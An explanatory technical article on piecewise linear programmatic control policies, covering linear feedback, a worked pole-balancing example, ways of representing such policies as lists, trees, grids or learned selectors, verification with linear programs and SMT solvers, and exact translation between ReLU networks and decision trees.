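# Piecewise linear programmatic policies: how they are represented, verified and read, and what they give up

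## Control policies, linear feedback and a small worked example

A piecewise linear policy is a rule for controlling a system, such as a robot arm or a car. It divides the system's states into regions and computes the action as a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, with different weights in each region. Written as a program, such a policy may take only a handful of if-then-else lines, whereas a neural network doing the same job typically has thousands of weights and nothing resembling code. Researchers in control engineering and machine learning study these policies mostly because they hope to get some of the skill of a learned controller in a form that people can inspect.

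### States, actions and feedback

The state of a system is the set of numbers needed to predict what it will do next. For a car, these might be position, heading and speed. An action is whatever the controller can set at a given moment, such as steering angle or throttle. The dynamics are the law that turns the present state and action into the next state. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) writes this law as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, eₜ), where x is the state, u the action and e a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state.

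When a system is connected to its policy, the state determines the action, the action changes the state, and the new state goes back into the policy. Control engineers call the system and policy together the closed loop. A thermostat is a household example, and FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a control textbook, also lists cruise control and aircraft flight control. Feedback corrects for things that nobody predicted, but the same summary notes that it carries sensor noise into the system's motion and, if poorly designed, can make the system unstable. It is therefore risky to judge a policy by looking at its actions one at a time, because a car may run off the road even when each steering command looks sensible.

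A reward is a score for each step. It might be high when the car moves quickly along the track and low when it slides off. The classic problem of optimal control is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, given the dynamics f. Reinforcement learning, in Recht's account, is the same problem with f unknown. The learner runs a policy in a simulator or on the real machine, records the states, actions and rewards, and uses the record to choose a better policy. Some methods fit a model of f to the record and plan with that model. Others estimate a Q-function, where Q(x, u) is the total reward from taking action u in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best action in x is the one with the largest Q. A third group skips both and adjusts the policy's own parameters in whatever direction raises the reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for one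 or more of these functions, which Recht sees as the only conceptual difference.

### Linear feedback, and where one rule is not enough

The simplest serious policy is linear feedback, u = −Kx. If x measures the distance from a target, the controller pushes back in proportion to the error, and K sets how hard. For one family of problems nothing beats it. Suppose the dynamics are linear and the cost of each step is quadratic, so that large errors and large actions are both expensive. Then the best policy over a long horizon is exactly u = −Kx, with K fixed. With a single state variable, dynamics xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + eₜ and a cost of qx² + ru² per step, Recht's formulas reduce to

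K = abM / (r + b²M), where M = q + a²M − (abM)² / (r + b²M).

Solving the right-hand equation for a positive M and substituting it into the left-hand one gives the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. Random noise raises the lowest achievable cost but doesn't change K. Recht argues that assuming linear dynamics is less restrictive than it sounds, because many systems are nearly linear over their working range and engineers work hard to keep them that way.

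The PID controller, one of the most common in industry, is also linear. Its output is a weighted sum of the present error, the error accumulated so far (the integral) and the error's rate of change (the derivative). The integral term removes any lasting offset, and the derivative term responds to where the error is heading. Strictly, a weighted sum plus a constant is affine, but people in the field routinely call it linear, and "linear rule" here covers both.

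Motors have limits, though, while the output of a linear rule grows in proportion to the error, however large the error is. These limits affect more than the choice of formula. *Null Controllability* (Hu and Lin, 2001) studies which states a bounded action can steer to the origin. For some linear systems, a bounded action cannot steer every state there, even though an unbounded action could.

A weak motor can also make it necessary to split a task into phases. Tedrake (2024), in the MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics*, considers a pendulum that a motor at the pivot must bring upright and keep there. If the motor's greatest torque is smaller than the torque from gravity when the pendulum is horizontal, the motor cannot lift the pendulum directly from some positions. It has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. The energy changes at a rate equal to the motor's torque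 times the angular velocity, so Tedrake's rule pushes in the direction of motion when the energy is too low and against it when the energy is too high. This brings the pendulum to the top but does not hold it there, because a small nudge can send it all the way round again. A different controller therefore has to take over near the top, at a threshold that Tedrake calls "somewhat arbitrary" in the demonstration code.

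When there is an obstacle in the way, no continuous control rule can bring a robot to its target from every starting point. The linear rule u = −k₀x drives the robot straight at the target, so from some starting points it hits the obstacle. Bending the rule smoothly around the obstacle sends some starts left and others right, but always leaves at least one in between from which the robot never arrives, whatever the rule's weights. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021) explain in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* that this follows from the topology of a space with a hole in it. Their controller instead switches between three modes. One uses the linear rule −k₀x, and the other two slide the robot around the obstacle at a constant distance, towards an auxiliary point on one side or the other. A margin between the switching conditions prevents rapid switching back and forth.

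Neither the energy-pumping rule nor the sliding rule is linear, so these cases support switching between rules, but not yet switching between *linear* rules. Piecewise linear policies also assume that linear pieces are good enough if there are enough of them. On a bounded set of states, linear pieces can approximate any continuous rule as closely as desired, but this does not settle how many pieces are needed.

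### What a program adds

A programmatic policy is written as code in a small language rather than stored as the weights of a neural network. Verma, Murali and colleagues named the approach in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and tested it on a simulated car-racing game. The designer first supplies a "sketch", a grammar that fixes the general shape of the program, here nested if-then-else tests with a PID controller in each branch. A search then fills in the tests and constants, guided by a neural network that already drives well.

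One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator and contains a single if statement. The target engine speed is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, in the simulator's units, and 0.40 otherwise. The three PID weights (3.97, 0.01 and 48.79) are the same in both branches. The program reads two of the 29 available sensors and fits on three lines. It is a piecewise linear policy if the last few sensor readings are counted as part of the state. The neural network that guided the search had three layers of 600 units each and some smaller layers.

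Programmatic policies are meant to be readable by a person and checkable by a solver. An engineer who reads one should be able to predict what the controller will do and spot a mistake before it causes damage. A solver should be able to settle whether a property holds in every state, while test runs cover only a sample of states. Verma and colleagues supported the claim about checking more strongly than the claim about reading. They proved that their programs' outputs stay within fixed bounds and change little from one step to the next as long as the relevant sensor readings are steady. Both properties concern the policy alone, and neither implies that the car stays on the track. To support readability, they printed the programs and remarked that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments".

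The approach is still in use. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists programs among the forms of policy that researchers choose because they are interpretable and verifiable, and *DiPRL* (2026) reports strong policies in a language whose only control flow is if-else. Designing the language by hand is laborious and restricts what a policy can express. Partly for this reason, *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) uses a language model to propose the program and a numerical optimiser to tune its constants. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), on programs for scheduling, treats linear models as readable in themselves but concedes that people struggle with large programs, and limits its own to a depth of four.

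### A system small enough to work by hand

A single state variable is enough to show most of these ideas at work. Let x be the lean of a balanced pole away from upright, in arbitrary units, and let x' be the lean one time step later:

x' = 1.5x + u + w

The action u is the motor's push and must lie between −1 and 1. The disturbance w can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1, with no assumption about which values are likely. If the motor does nothing and the air is still, the lean grows by half at every step, for example from 0.4 to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.35. The policy is three lines long.

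```
if x < -1:        u = 1
else if x <= 1:   u = -x
else:             u = -1
```

It pushes back in proportion to the lean when the lean is small, and as hard as the motor allows when it is not. At x = 1 the middle and right-hand rules both give −1, and at x = −1 the middle and left-hand rules both give 1, so the action never jumps. (A neural network with two hidden units of the common ReLU type can compute the same function.)

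Substituting each rule into the dynamics gives the closed loop. In the middle region, 1.5x + u + w becomes 1.5x − x + w, which is 0.5x + w. In the outer regions, the rules only add or subtract 1.

| Region | Action | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| x below −1 | u = 1 | x' = 1.5x + 1 + w |
| x from −1 to 1 | u = −x | x' = 0.5x + w |
| x above 1 | u = −1 | x' = 1.5x − 1 + w |

With no disturbance, if the lean starts at x = 0.8, the action is −0.8 and the next state is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The lean halves in the same way at every later step. If it starts at 1.6, the motor is at its limit, so the next state is 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, then 2.1 − 1 = 1.1, then 1.65 − 1 = 0.65, which is back in the middle region. The table below shows four steps from these and some other starting points, rounded to three decimals.

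| Start | w at every step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.238 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 1.85 | 1.775 | 1.663 | 1.494 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.95 | 2.025 | 2.138 | 2.306 |

With a = 1.5, b = 1 and a cost of x² + 2u² per step, the LQR formulas give M = 4 and K = 1, which is the middle rule, u = −x. LQR does not account for the limit on u. For a single linear rule u = −Kx to stay within that limit for every lean up to 1.6, K can be no larger than 0.625, and the closed loop is then at best x' = 0.875x + w. Under a constant disturbance of 0.1, that loop settles at a lean of 0.8. The three-region policy settles at 0.2 because it can respond more strongly near upright and still respect the limit further out.

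They cannot make the motor stronger. At x = 2 with no disturbance, the strongest available push gives 3 − 1 = 2, which leaves the pole no closer to upright. Beyond 2 it falls further whatever the policy, so with no disturbance the states that answer Hu and Lin's question are those strictly between −2 and 2. Of the two runs that start at 1.9, the one with no disturbance recovers slowly and reaches the middle region on the sixth step, while the one with a steady disturbance of 0.1 never recovers. Someone who tested the policy only without a disturbance would have called 1.9 safe. Finding the states that are safe against every allowed disturbance takes a proof about the closed loop.

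### Linear programs and SMT solvers

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. The inequalities define a flat-sided shape, and if that shape is bounded, a best point lies at one of its corners. Standard software solves such problems routinely.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The constraints may include "or" and "if", so a single query can cover all three branches of the policy. The solver searches for values that satisfy every constraint or a proof that none exist, so we prove a property by giving the solver the property's negation.

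For the pole, a linear program can find the largest lean that can follow a state in the middle region. It maximises 0.5x + w with x between −1 and 1 and w between −0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0.6 at the corner x = 1, w = 0.1. An SMT solver can check the whole policy and the dynamics for a case where x is between −1.9 and 1.9 but x' is greater than 1.9. Such cases exist, and the solver could return x = 1.9 with w = 0.1.

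## Ways of writing down a piecewise linear policy

The solver has to consider three cases for the pole because the policy has three regions. Any piecewise linear policy splits into cases in this way, and one formula covers them all:

u = cᵢ · x + dᵢ, where i = region(x)

Here x holds the n state variables, cᵢ holds one weight for each of them, and dᵢ is a constant. The function region(x) returns the index of the region that contains x. For the pole, the middle region has weight −1 and constant 0, while the outer regions have weight 0 and constants 1 and −1. A system with several actions needs a separate weighted sum for each action.

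Once the region is known, computing the action takes only n multiplications and some additions. The forms differ in how they find the region, which also affects how readable the policy is. Wabartha and Pineau (2024) point out in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* that a policy made of simple rules can still be hard to interpret if the assignment of states to rules is complicated.

### Ordered if-then-else lists

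The three-line program for the pole is an ordered list. Anderson, Verma and colleagues use such lists as safe backups for neural policies in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020). They store each list as pairs of a rule and a test. A rule applies where its own test holds and every earlier test fails.

| Test | Rule | Region |
|---|---|---|
| x < −1 | u = 1 | x below −1 |
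| x ≤ 1 | u = −x | x from −1 to 1 |
| anything else | u = −1 | x above 1 |

At a lean of −1.5, the first two tests both hold, and the program uses the first line because it comes first. If the two lines were swapped, the program would output a push of 1.5, which is more than the motor can give. A reader therefore can't understand a line far down a long list without also reading the lines above it.

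A list of N rules can take up to N − 1 tests to reach a decision, and each new rule adds one region. If every test is a single linear inequality, the regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. If tests join inequalities with "and", a later region can have a hole or be split into separate parts. For example, if the pole's program began with "if −1 ≤ x ≤ 1", its "else" would cover leans to both the left and the right, which need opposite pushes.

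Model predictive control (MPC) can produce much longer lists. An MPC controller predicts several steps ahead, finds the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective within the limits, applies the first action and plans again. With a linear model, linear limits and a quadratic objective, the best action is a continuous piecewise linear function of the state. Engineers can therefore compute every region in advance and leave the controller only a look-up. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (Silva and Silvestre, 2026) uses this method, which is called explicit MPC.

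The pole policy is a small explicit MPC law. Suppose the controller plans one step ahead, ignores the disturbance, and minimizes 2u² + 4x'², where u is the push, x' = 1.5x + u is the next lean, and the 4 is M from the LQR formulas. The minimum is where 12u + 12x = 0, which gives u = −x. When −x is beyond the motor's limit, the best push is the limit itself.

The simplest look-up checks each region's inequalities in turn until it finds the region that contains the state. The motor-speed controller in *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021) has 13 regions and runs this search on a cheap chip. With thousands of regions this search becomes slow, and a tree is faster.

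### Trees that test one variable at a time

In a tree, the result of each test decides which test comes next. The pole policy looks like this:

```
x < -1?
  yes: u = 1
  no:  x <= 1?
         yes: u = -x
         no:  u = -1
```

Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which holds a rule. An axis-aligned tree compares one variable with a threshold at each test, so each leaf covers a box, which may be unbounded in some directions. Each test takes little memory because it stores only a variable name and a threshold.

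A tree of depth D can have up to 2ᴰ leaves but needs at most D tests per decision. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves and needs ten tests, whereas an ordered list with as many rules could need 1,023. The pole's tree is too small and lopsided to save any tests over the list.

Leaves may hold constants or linear rules. Constants suit a system that chooses from a finite set of actions. In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot on a hillside grid that must reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle. The robot slides south one time in ten. An exact tree for the best policy had 33 nodes, counting tests and leaves. When they allowed the probability of success to fall by up to 0.001, they got a five-node tree that sends the robot up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down.

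Constant leaves are wasteful when the action is continuous. A tree that must stay within 0.1 of the pole policy's action at every lean needs ten constant leaves, whereas three linear leaves reproduce the policy exactly. It needs ten because the actions range from −1 to 1 and each constant can cover only an interval of width 0.2.

### Oblique trees with linear leaves

Boxes also fit poorly when the correct border is diagonal. Suppose the pole's state included its lean x₁ and the lean's rate of change x₂, and the correct response depended on whether x₁ + x₂ was positive. An axis-aligned tree can only approximate that border with a staircase. If the border is the diagonal of a square, a staircase with ten equal steps takes 19 tests and still puts at least 2.5% of the square on the wrong side.

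An oblique tree needs one test, because it can compare a weighted sum with a threshold. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) describes the axis-aligned tree as the special case in which each test has only one nonzero weight. It also likens an oblique test to the way engineers combine the condition of a bridge's parts into a health index and act when the index crosses a threshold. That weighted sum is meaningful in itself, but a sum of, for example, an angle and a velocity may not be.

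Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, define the whole class with a grammar of three lines:

```
E ::= C | if B then E else E
B ::= P · X + v <= 0
C ::= P · X + v
```

A program E is either a linear rule C or a test B with a smaller program on each side. X is the state, and every test and rule has its own weights P and constant v. The pole policy in this grammar is

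```
if x + 1 <= 0 then 1 else (if x - 1 <= 0 then -x else -1)
```

The first test now includes x = −1, which makes no difference because both rules give 1 there. The grammar has no "and", but nested tests can express it. "If A and B then E₁ else E₂" becomes "if A then (if B then E₁ else E₂) else E₂", which repeats E₂.

In an oblique decision tree of depth D with n inputs and linear leaves, each test is stored as n + 1 numbers, as is each leaf if the action is a single number. A decision requires at most D + 1 weighted sums, and each leaf covers a convex region with at most D flat sides. *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees* (2025) applies this kind of tree to MPC.

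Finding one region among N takes about log₂N tests if the tree is balanced, according to *Efficient evaluation of mp-MIQP solutions using lifting* (2013). For a spacecraft controller that plans 51 steps ahead, Silva and Silvestre report look-ups in under 300 nanoseconds from a tree that occupies 10.5 megabytes. This tree is small enough for the flight computer of a miniature satellite, but too large for a person to read in practice. A tree shortens the search but does not reduce the number of regions, which in the worst case can grow exponentially with the planning horizon.

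### Grids and nearest centres

In a grid, the designer cuts the range of each variable into equal intervals, so the program can find the right box by division and rounding, without any tests. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023) train a neural network that assigns one linear rule to each box. Their worked example has two variables, each between −2 and 2, and intervals of length 2, which makes four boxes. The state (−1, 0.5) falls in the box where x₁ is negative and x₂ is not. The learned rule there is roughly u = −0.204 − 1.801x₁ − 1.868x₂, which gives an action of 0.66.

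The look-up takes one division per variable, however many boxes there are. But the grid can take too much memory, because k intervals for each of n variables make kⁿ boxes. Ten intervals give 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for twelve. With linear rules, a coarser grid can be good enough. On one two-variable benchmark, Tian and colleagues needed four boxes to reach a target reward with linear rules and 100 with constant actions. On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, a single box was enough. The policy there is one linear rule, so this benchmark is no evidence that a policy needs several pieces.

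Regions can also vary in shape and size. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) places centres in the state space (12 of them in one two-dimensional task), and each state takes the rule of its nearest centre. The borders are still flat, because comparing a state x's squared distances to two centres, |x − p|² and |x − q|², leaves a linear inequality once the |x|² terms cancel. The simplest look-up computes the distance to every centre, and there are as many regions as centres, whatever the dimension.

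### A learned selector over shared rules

Wabartha and Pineau use a small set of linear rules, 8 or 64 in their main experiments, and train a neural network to choose which one to apply at every step. In their cart-and-pole task the state has five features, so eight rules have 40 weights and a shared constant. The network that chooses among them has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, with more than two million weights in total.

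The selector can produce much more complicated borders than a small tree and can use the same rule in many separate places. If its hidden units are ReLUs, the regions have flat sides. Wabartha and Pineau also allow other kinds of unit, and smooth ones can produce curved borders, in which case the policy is not piecewise linear as defined here. In their control experiments, a further function squashes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so the output is linear in each region only before that step. They acknowledge that a person can read all the rules but not the reason the selector chooses one.

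### Programs that switch between PID controllers

The PID branches in Verma and colleagues' programs use past sensor readings as well as the present one. Let r₁ be the latest reading, r₂ the one before it, and so on. In their car-racing programs, the present error is the target minus r₁, the accumulated error is the sum of the last five errors, and the rate-of-change term is r₂ − r₁.

The latest readings alone do not determine the action. Take the branch of their accelerator program that aims for an engine speed of 0.44. If the engine speed has held steady at 0.40, the output is 0.16. If it has just risen to 0.40 after holding at 0.39, the output is −0.33. With all five readings in the state, the ambiguity disappears. Substituting the three terms and collecting the weights gives

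u = 1.7688 − 52.77r₁ + 48.78r₂ − 0.01(r₃ + r₄ + r₅)

This is a linear rule in five variables. The other branch differs only in its constant, which is 1.608. The car's position on the track decides the branch, so the state has six variables in total instead of two. The closed loop must also update the stored readings by moving each one down a place, which is a linear operation. If a controller adds up errors from the start, a running total can serve as the extra variable.

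The table compares the forms for n state variables and one action.

| Form | Memory | Cost of one decision | Shape of regions | Number of regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered list | a test and a rule per line | up to one test per line | convex if each test is one inequality | one per line |
| Axis-aligned tree, depth D | a variable and threshold per test, a constant or rule per leaf | up to D comparisons | boxes | up to 2ᴰ |
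| Oblique tree, depth D | n + 1 numbers per test and per leaf | up to D + 1 weighted sums | convex, with flat sides | up to 2ᴰ |
| Grid, k intervals per variable | one rule per box | n divisions and one weighted sum | equal boxes | kⁿ |
| Learned selector | a neural network and a few rules | one pass through the network | set by the network, often irregular | not limited by the number of rules |
| PID program | as for a list or tree, plus recent readings | as for a list or tree | as for a list or tree, with readings as variables | as for a list or tree |

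### Regions and distinct rules

A policy often has more regions than distinct linear rules. If the pole's MPC controller plans two pushes instead of one, its plans fall into five regions. For leans between −1 and 1, neither push reaches the motor's limit. Between 1 and 4/3, and between −4/3 and −1, only the first does. Further out, both do. Since the controller applies only the first push before it plans again, it needs just three rules.

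Silva and Silvestre use this to save memory by dropping the later actions in each plan and merging leaves whose remaining rules are identical. Neighbouring regions also share most of their borders, so *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) estimates memory from the number of distinct borders and distinct rules. *Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression* (2021) notes that storing M distinct rules for one action takes (n + 1)M numbers, however many regions use them. *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (2022) reviews bounds on how large a ReLU network must be to reproduce a given function, and some of these depend separately on the number of regions and the number of distinct rules.

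A policy with fewer rules may require the reader to follow more complicated conditions. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) simplifies an oblique tree for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Merging leaves reduces the policy to two rules that perform as well as the original neural policy. One rule, 0.8x + 0.4, applies if any of three conditions holds, and the other, 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, applies if none does, where x is the rescaled position and v is the rescaled velocity. By the paper's own measure, the policy has size 16, with 5 from the two rules and 11 from the conditions.

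Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call each merged set one region, even though it may be a union of several convex pieces that a solver may still have to treat as separate cases. The car program similarly has two distinct rules but three convex regions, because its "else" covers the track on both sides of a narrow central strip. A claim that a policy has "eight pieces" is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether the pieces are rules or regions. Eight rules are quick to read, but a selector could spread them over thousands of regions.

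### Jumps at the borders

The pole policy is continuous, meaning that its action never jumps. Explicit MPC laws for linear systems with quadratic costs share this property, as *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024) sets out. Nothing in the three-line grammar requires it. For two neighbouring rules to agree everywhere on a border w · x = b, they must satisfy

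c₂ = c₁ + tw and d₂ = d₁ − tb

for some number t. Given the first rule and the border, a designer who wants continuity can choose only t, where a free choice of the second rule would allow n + 1 numbers. Continuity therefore costs flexibility, and methods that fit each region separately usually give it up. In the four-box example of Tian and colleagues, the action at x₂ = 1 jumps from −2.07 to −2.24 as x₁ passes zero. The car program's output jumps by 0.16 at the edge of the central strip.

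A policy can avoid jumps between the boxes of a grid by storing an action at each corner instead of a rule for each box. In two dimensions, a diagonal splits each box into two triangles, and the actions at a triangle's three corners determine one linear rule. Neighbouring triangles share two corners, so their rules agree along the common edge. *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) uses the same construction in any number of dimensions, though the number of pieces still grows with the number of grid points.

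Small jumps may do no harm, but sometimes the closed loop keeps crossing a border and the action keeps switching, which engineers call chattering. Suppose someone shortens the pole policy to two rules, u = −1 when x is positive and u = 1 otherwise. From a lean of 0.4 with no disturbance, the next lean is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the one after that is −0.6 + 1 = 0.4. The motor reverses at full force on every step and the pole never settles. Berkane and colleagues prevent chattering by placing a margin between their switching conditions, but the controller must then remember its current mode, which becomes part of the state.

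Experiments with learned policies have found little damage from jumps. Wabartha and Pineau replaced 100 consecutive actions of a simulated running robot with random ones, and their policies lost no more reward overall than a standard neural policy did. This mostly tests recovery from a large disturbance. Tian and colleagues' noise test is more direct, because errors in the measured state can push it across a border. In that test, reward fell about as fast as it did for ordinary networks. However, reward may not reflect chattering if it doesn't account for wear on the motor. Wabartha and Pineau did see their policy sometimes oscillate between two rules in the cart-and-pole task.

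Jumps can also invalidate a proof. In continuous time, if the rules on both sides of a border push the state towards it, the equations of motion may have no solution in the ordinary sense once the state gets there. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) assumes a controller that has no memory and is locally Lipschitz continuous, which means that near any state the action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. The three-region pole policy meets both conditions, but the car program as written meets neither. Adding past readings to the state would make the program memoryless, but its action would still jump. The SMT query for the pole, which is in discrete time, doesn't require a continuous policy because the solver handles each region as a separate case.

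## How a ReLU network relates to a piecewise linear program

The pole policy also fits in one line of arithmetic:

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(z) means max(0, z), so this is a neural network with one input, two hidden units and one output. It gives the same action as the three-line program at every lean. More generally, any network whose hidden units are all ReLUs computes a piecewise linear function. The piecewise linear policies usually called readable therefore differ from the neural ones usually called opaque mostly in how many pieces they have and how they store them.

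### One activation pattern, one linear rule

A ReLU unit is on if its weighted sum z is positive, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. The activation pattern for a given input is the record of which units are on, so two units have four conceivable patterns.

| ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x − 1) | Condition on x | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ −1 | 1 |
| on | off | −1 < x ≤ 1 | 1 − (x + 1) = −x |
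| on | on | x > 1 | 1 − (x + 1) + (x − 1) = −1 |
| off | on | x ≤ −1 and x > 1 | none |

A lean cannot be both at most −1 and greater than 1, so the last pattern never occurs. The other three patterns correspond to the three regions of the pole policy.

The same thing happens in any network with one hidden layer. Let the hidden units compute z = Wx + b, and let the output be u = v · ReLU(z) + c. Fix a pattern, and write D for the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then ReLU(z) is just Dz, and

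u = (vDW)x + (vDb + c)

This is one linear rule. With more layers, the same substitution works one layer at a time. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) write the resulting weights as the product of the network's weight matrices, with the columns for inactive units set to zero.

The borders are also linear, because once the pattern of the earlier layers is fixed, each unit's on-or-off condition is a linear inequality in the state. The states that share a pattern therefore form a convex region with flat sides. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove this in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* and warn that much of the literature confuses these regions with the linear pieces of the function. The two can differ because neighbouring patterns can give the same rule, for example when a whole later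 layer is off on both sides of the border.

Crossing a border normally switches one unit on or off, which adds or removes that unit's contribution to the rule. The unit's sum is zero at the border, so the action doesn't jump there. In the notation used earlier for continuous policies, the new rule is c₂ = c₁ + tw, where w holds the unit's weights and t is the unit's effect on the output.

### Translating a network into a tree

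Orfanos and Lelis turn a trained ReLU network into an oblique tree that gives the same output for every input. The tree has one level per hidden unit, and each test compares that unit's weighted sum with zero. For the pole's network, the result is

```
x + 1 <= 0?
  yes: x - 1 <= 0?
         yes: u = 1
         no:  u = x     (no state gets here)
  no:  x - 1 <= 0?
         yes: u = -x
         no:  u = -1
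```

Cutting the dead branch leaves the pole program as it appeared earlier in their three-line grammar.

Deeper networks need an extra step, because a unit in the second layer takes the outputs of other units as its input, while a test in the tree has to refer to the state. On any path through the tree, however, the earlier tests have already settled which units are on. The algorithm replaces each of those by its weighted sum and each of the others by zero. To see this at work, write the pole policy with two hidden layers of one unit each:

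h₁ = ReLU(1 − x), h₂ = ReLU(2 − h₁), u = 1 − h₂

If the first unit is off (x ≥ 1), then h₁ = 0 and the second unit's sum is 2. The second unit could be off only if 2 ≤ 0, so that branch can't be reached, and the remaining leaf is u = 1 − 2 = −1. If the first unit is on, then h₁ = 1 − x and the second unit's sum is 2 − (1 − x) = x + 1. The test is then x + 1 ≤ 0, with u = 1 if it holds and u = −x if it fails. The second unit produces a different test on each path, which is how a small network can represent a large tree.

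Orfanos and Lelis prove by induction over the layers that the tree and the network always give the same output. The method also works for leaky ReLUs, which output a small multiple of z when z is negative. For these, the algorithm substitutes that multiple instead of zero.

A full tree has 64 leaves for six hidden units and 4.3 billion for 32, so most of its branches must be removed. A linear program can check whether any state satisfies all the tests on a path, and removing paths that no state can follow doesn't change the policy. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) avoids generating superfluous branches. Its trees grow only polynomially with the width of the widest layer if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed.

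Orfanos and Lelis instead run the network and cut every branch that no run enters. This is simple, but the proof that the tree is equivalent to the network no longer applies. If the pole policy were run only from leans between −1 and 1, no run would leave the middle region, and the pruned tree would compute u = −x everywhere. At a lean of 1.6 it would command a push of 1.6, which the motor cannot give.

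### How the translated policies performed

Only the policy network needs translating into a program, so Orfanos and Lelis could keep it small and still use a large network (two layers of 256 units) to estimate the Q-function during training. They tested policies with six and 32 hidden units on eight simulated control tasks. The table compares their average rewards (higher is better) with those of two earlier methods. NDPS is Verma and colleagues' program search, and π-PRL is Qiu and Zhu's method, which trains a tree of depth six directly by gradient descent. The last column gives the approximate number of activation patterns that the 32-unit policies used over 100 episodes.

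| Task | NDPS | π-PRL | 6 units | 32 units | Patterns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −5.8 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 | 510 |
| Walker2d | 3,672 | 5,178 | 4,797 | 5,238 | 340 |
| Hopper | 1,646 | 3,535 | 3,715 | 3,749 | 680 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,569 | 10,773 | 7,741 | 11,428 | 2,000 |
| Ant | 4,875 | 5,680 | 4,263 | 5,665 | 2,200 |
| Swimmer | 335 | 340 | 366 | 271 | 190 |
| BipedalWalker | 273 | 274 | 297 | 301 | 5,000 |
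| Pendulum | −147 | −145 | −137 | −142 | 260 |

The six-unit policies beat NDPS on seven tasks and π-PRL on five, but π-PRL was far ahead on HalfCheetah and Ant. With 32 units, the gap closed on both. Orfanos and Lelis also tried VIPER, which trains an axis-aligned tree to imitate a neural policy. The six-unit policies beat this tree on all eight tasks when its leaves held constants, and on five when they held linear rules. Each average comes from only three to five training runs, so the small differences, such as those on Pendulum, mean little. On six of the tasks, a smooth function also squashes the output of each leaf, as in Wabartha and Pineau's control experiments.

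These results suggest that a special search through programs is unnecessary when the language has only if-then-else and linear rules, because ordinary reinforcement learning followed by translation does about as well or better. However, the programs are short only when the network is tiny. Orfanos and Lelis report depths of 8 to 12 for the pruned 32-unit trees, but these figures are the base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns, which is the depth of a perfectly balanced tree. Real paths may be longer, and even the smallest of these trees has around 190 leaves.

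A network with a single hidden unit was enough for Mountain Car. The program translated from it has one test and two rules, and velocity dominates both the test and the rule for moving right. Orfanos and Lelis simplified the program by hand to "push left when moving left, otherwise push right", much like Tedrake's rule for pumping energy into the pendulum. The reward fell from 92.8 to 92.2, still above the 90 that counts as solving the task.

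*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) shows how quickly exact translations grow on ordinary prediction tasks. Networks with hidden layers of 8 and 4 units became trees of 39 to 398 nodes after pruning, while a network with layers of 64 and 32 units became a tree of 7,638,684 nodes. Every tree performed exactly as well as its network, but knowing that a network is equivalent to a decision tree is almost no help in judging whether a person could read it.

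### From program back to network

Conversely, any piecewise linear program whose output never jumps can be written as a ReLU network, because Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that these networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function (recounted in Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*). The basic building block is the identity max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), which selects the larger of two linear rules with a single unit. *Hinge Regression Tree* (2026) uses this identity to explain why trees that compare two linear scores at each node have much the same expressive power as ReLU networks.

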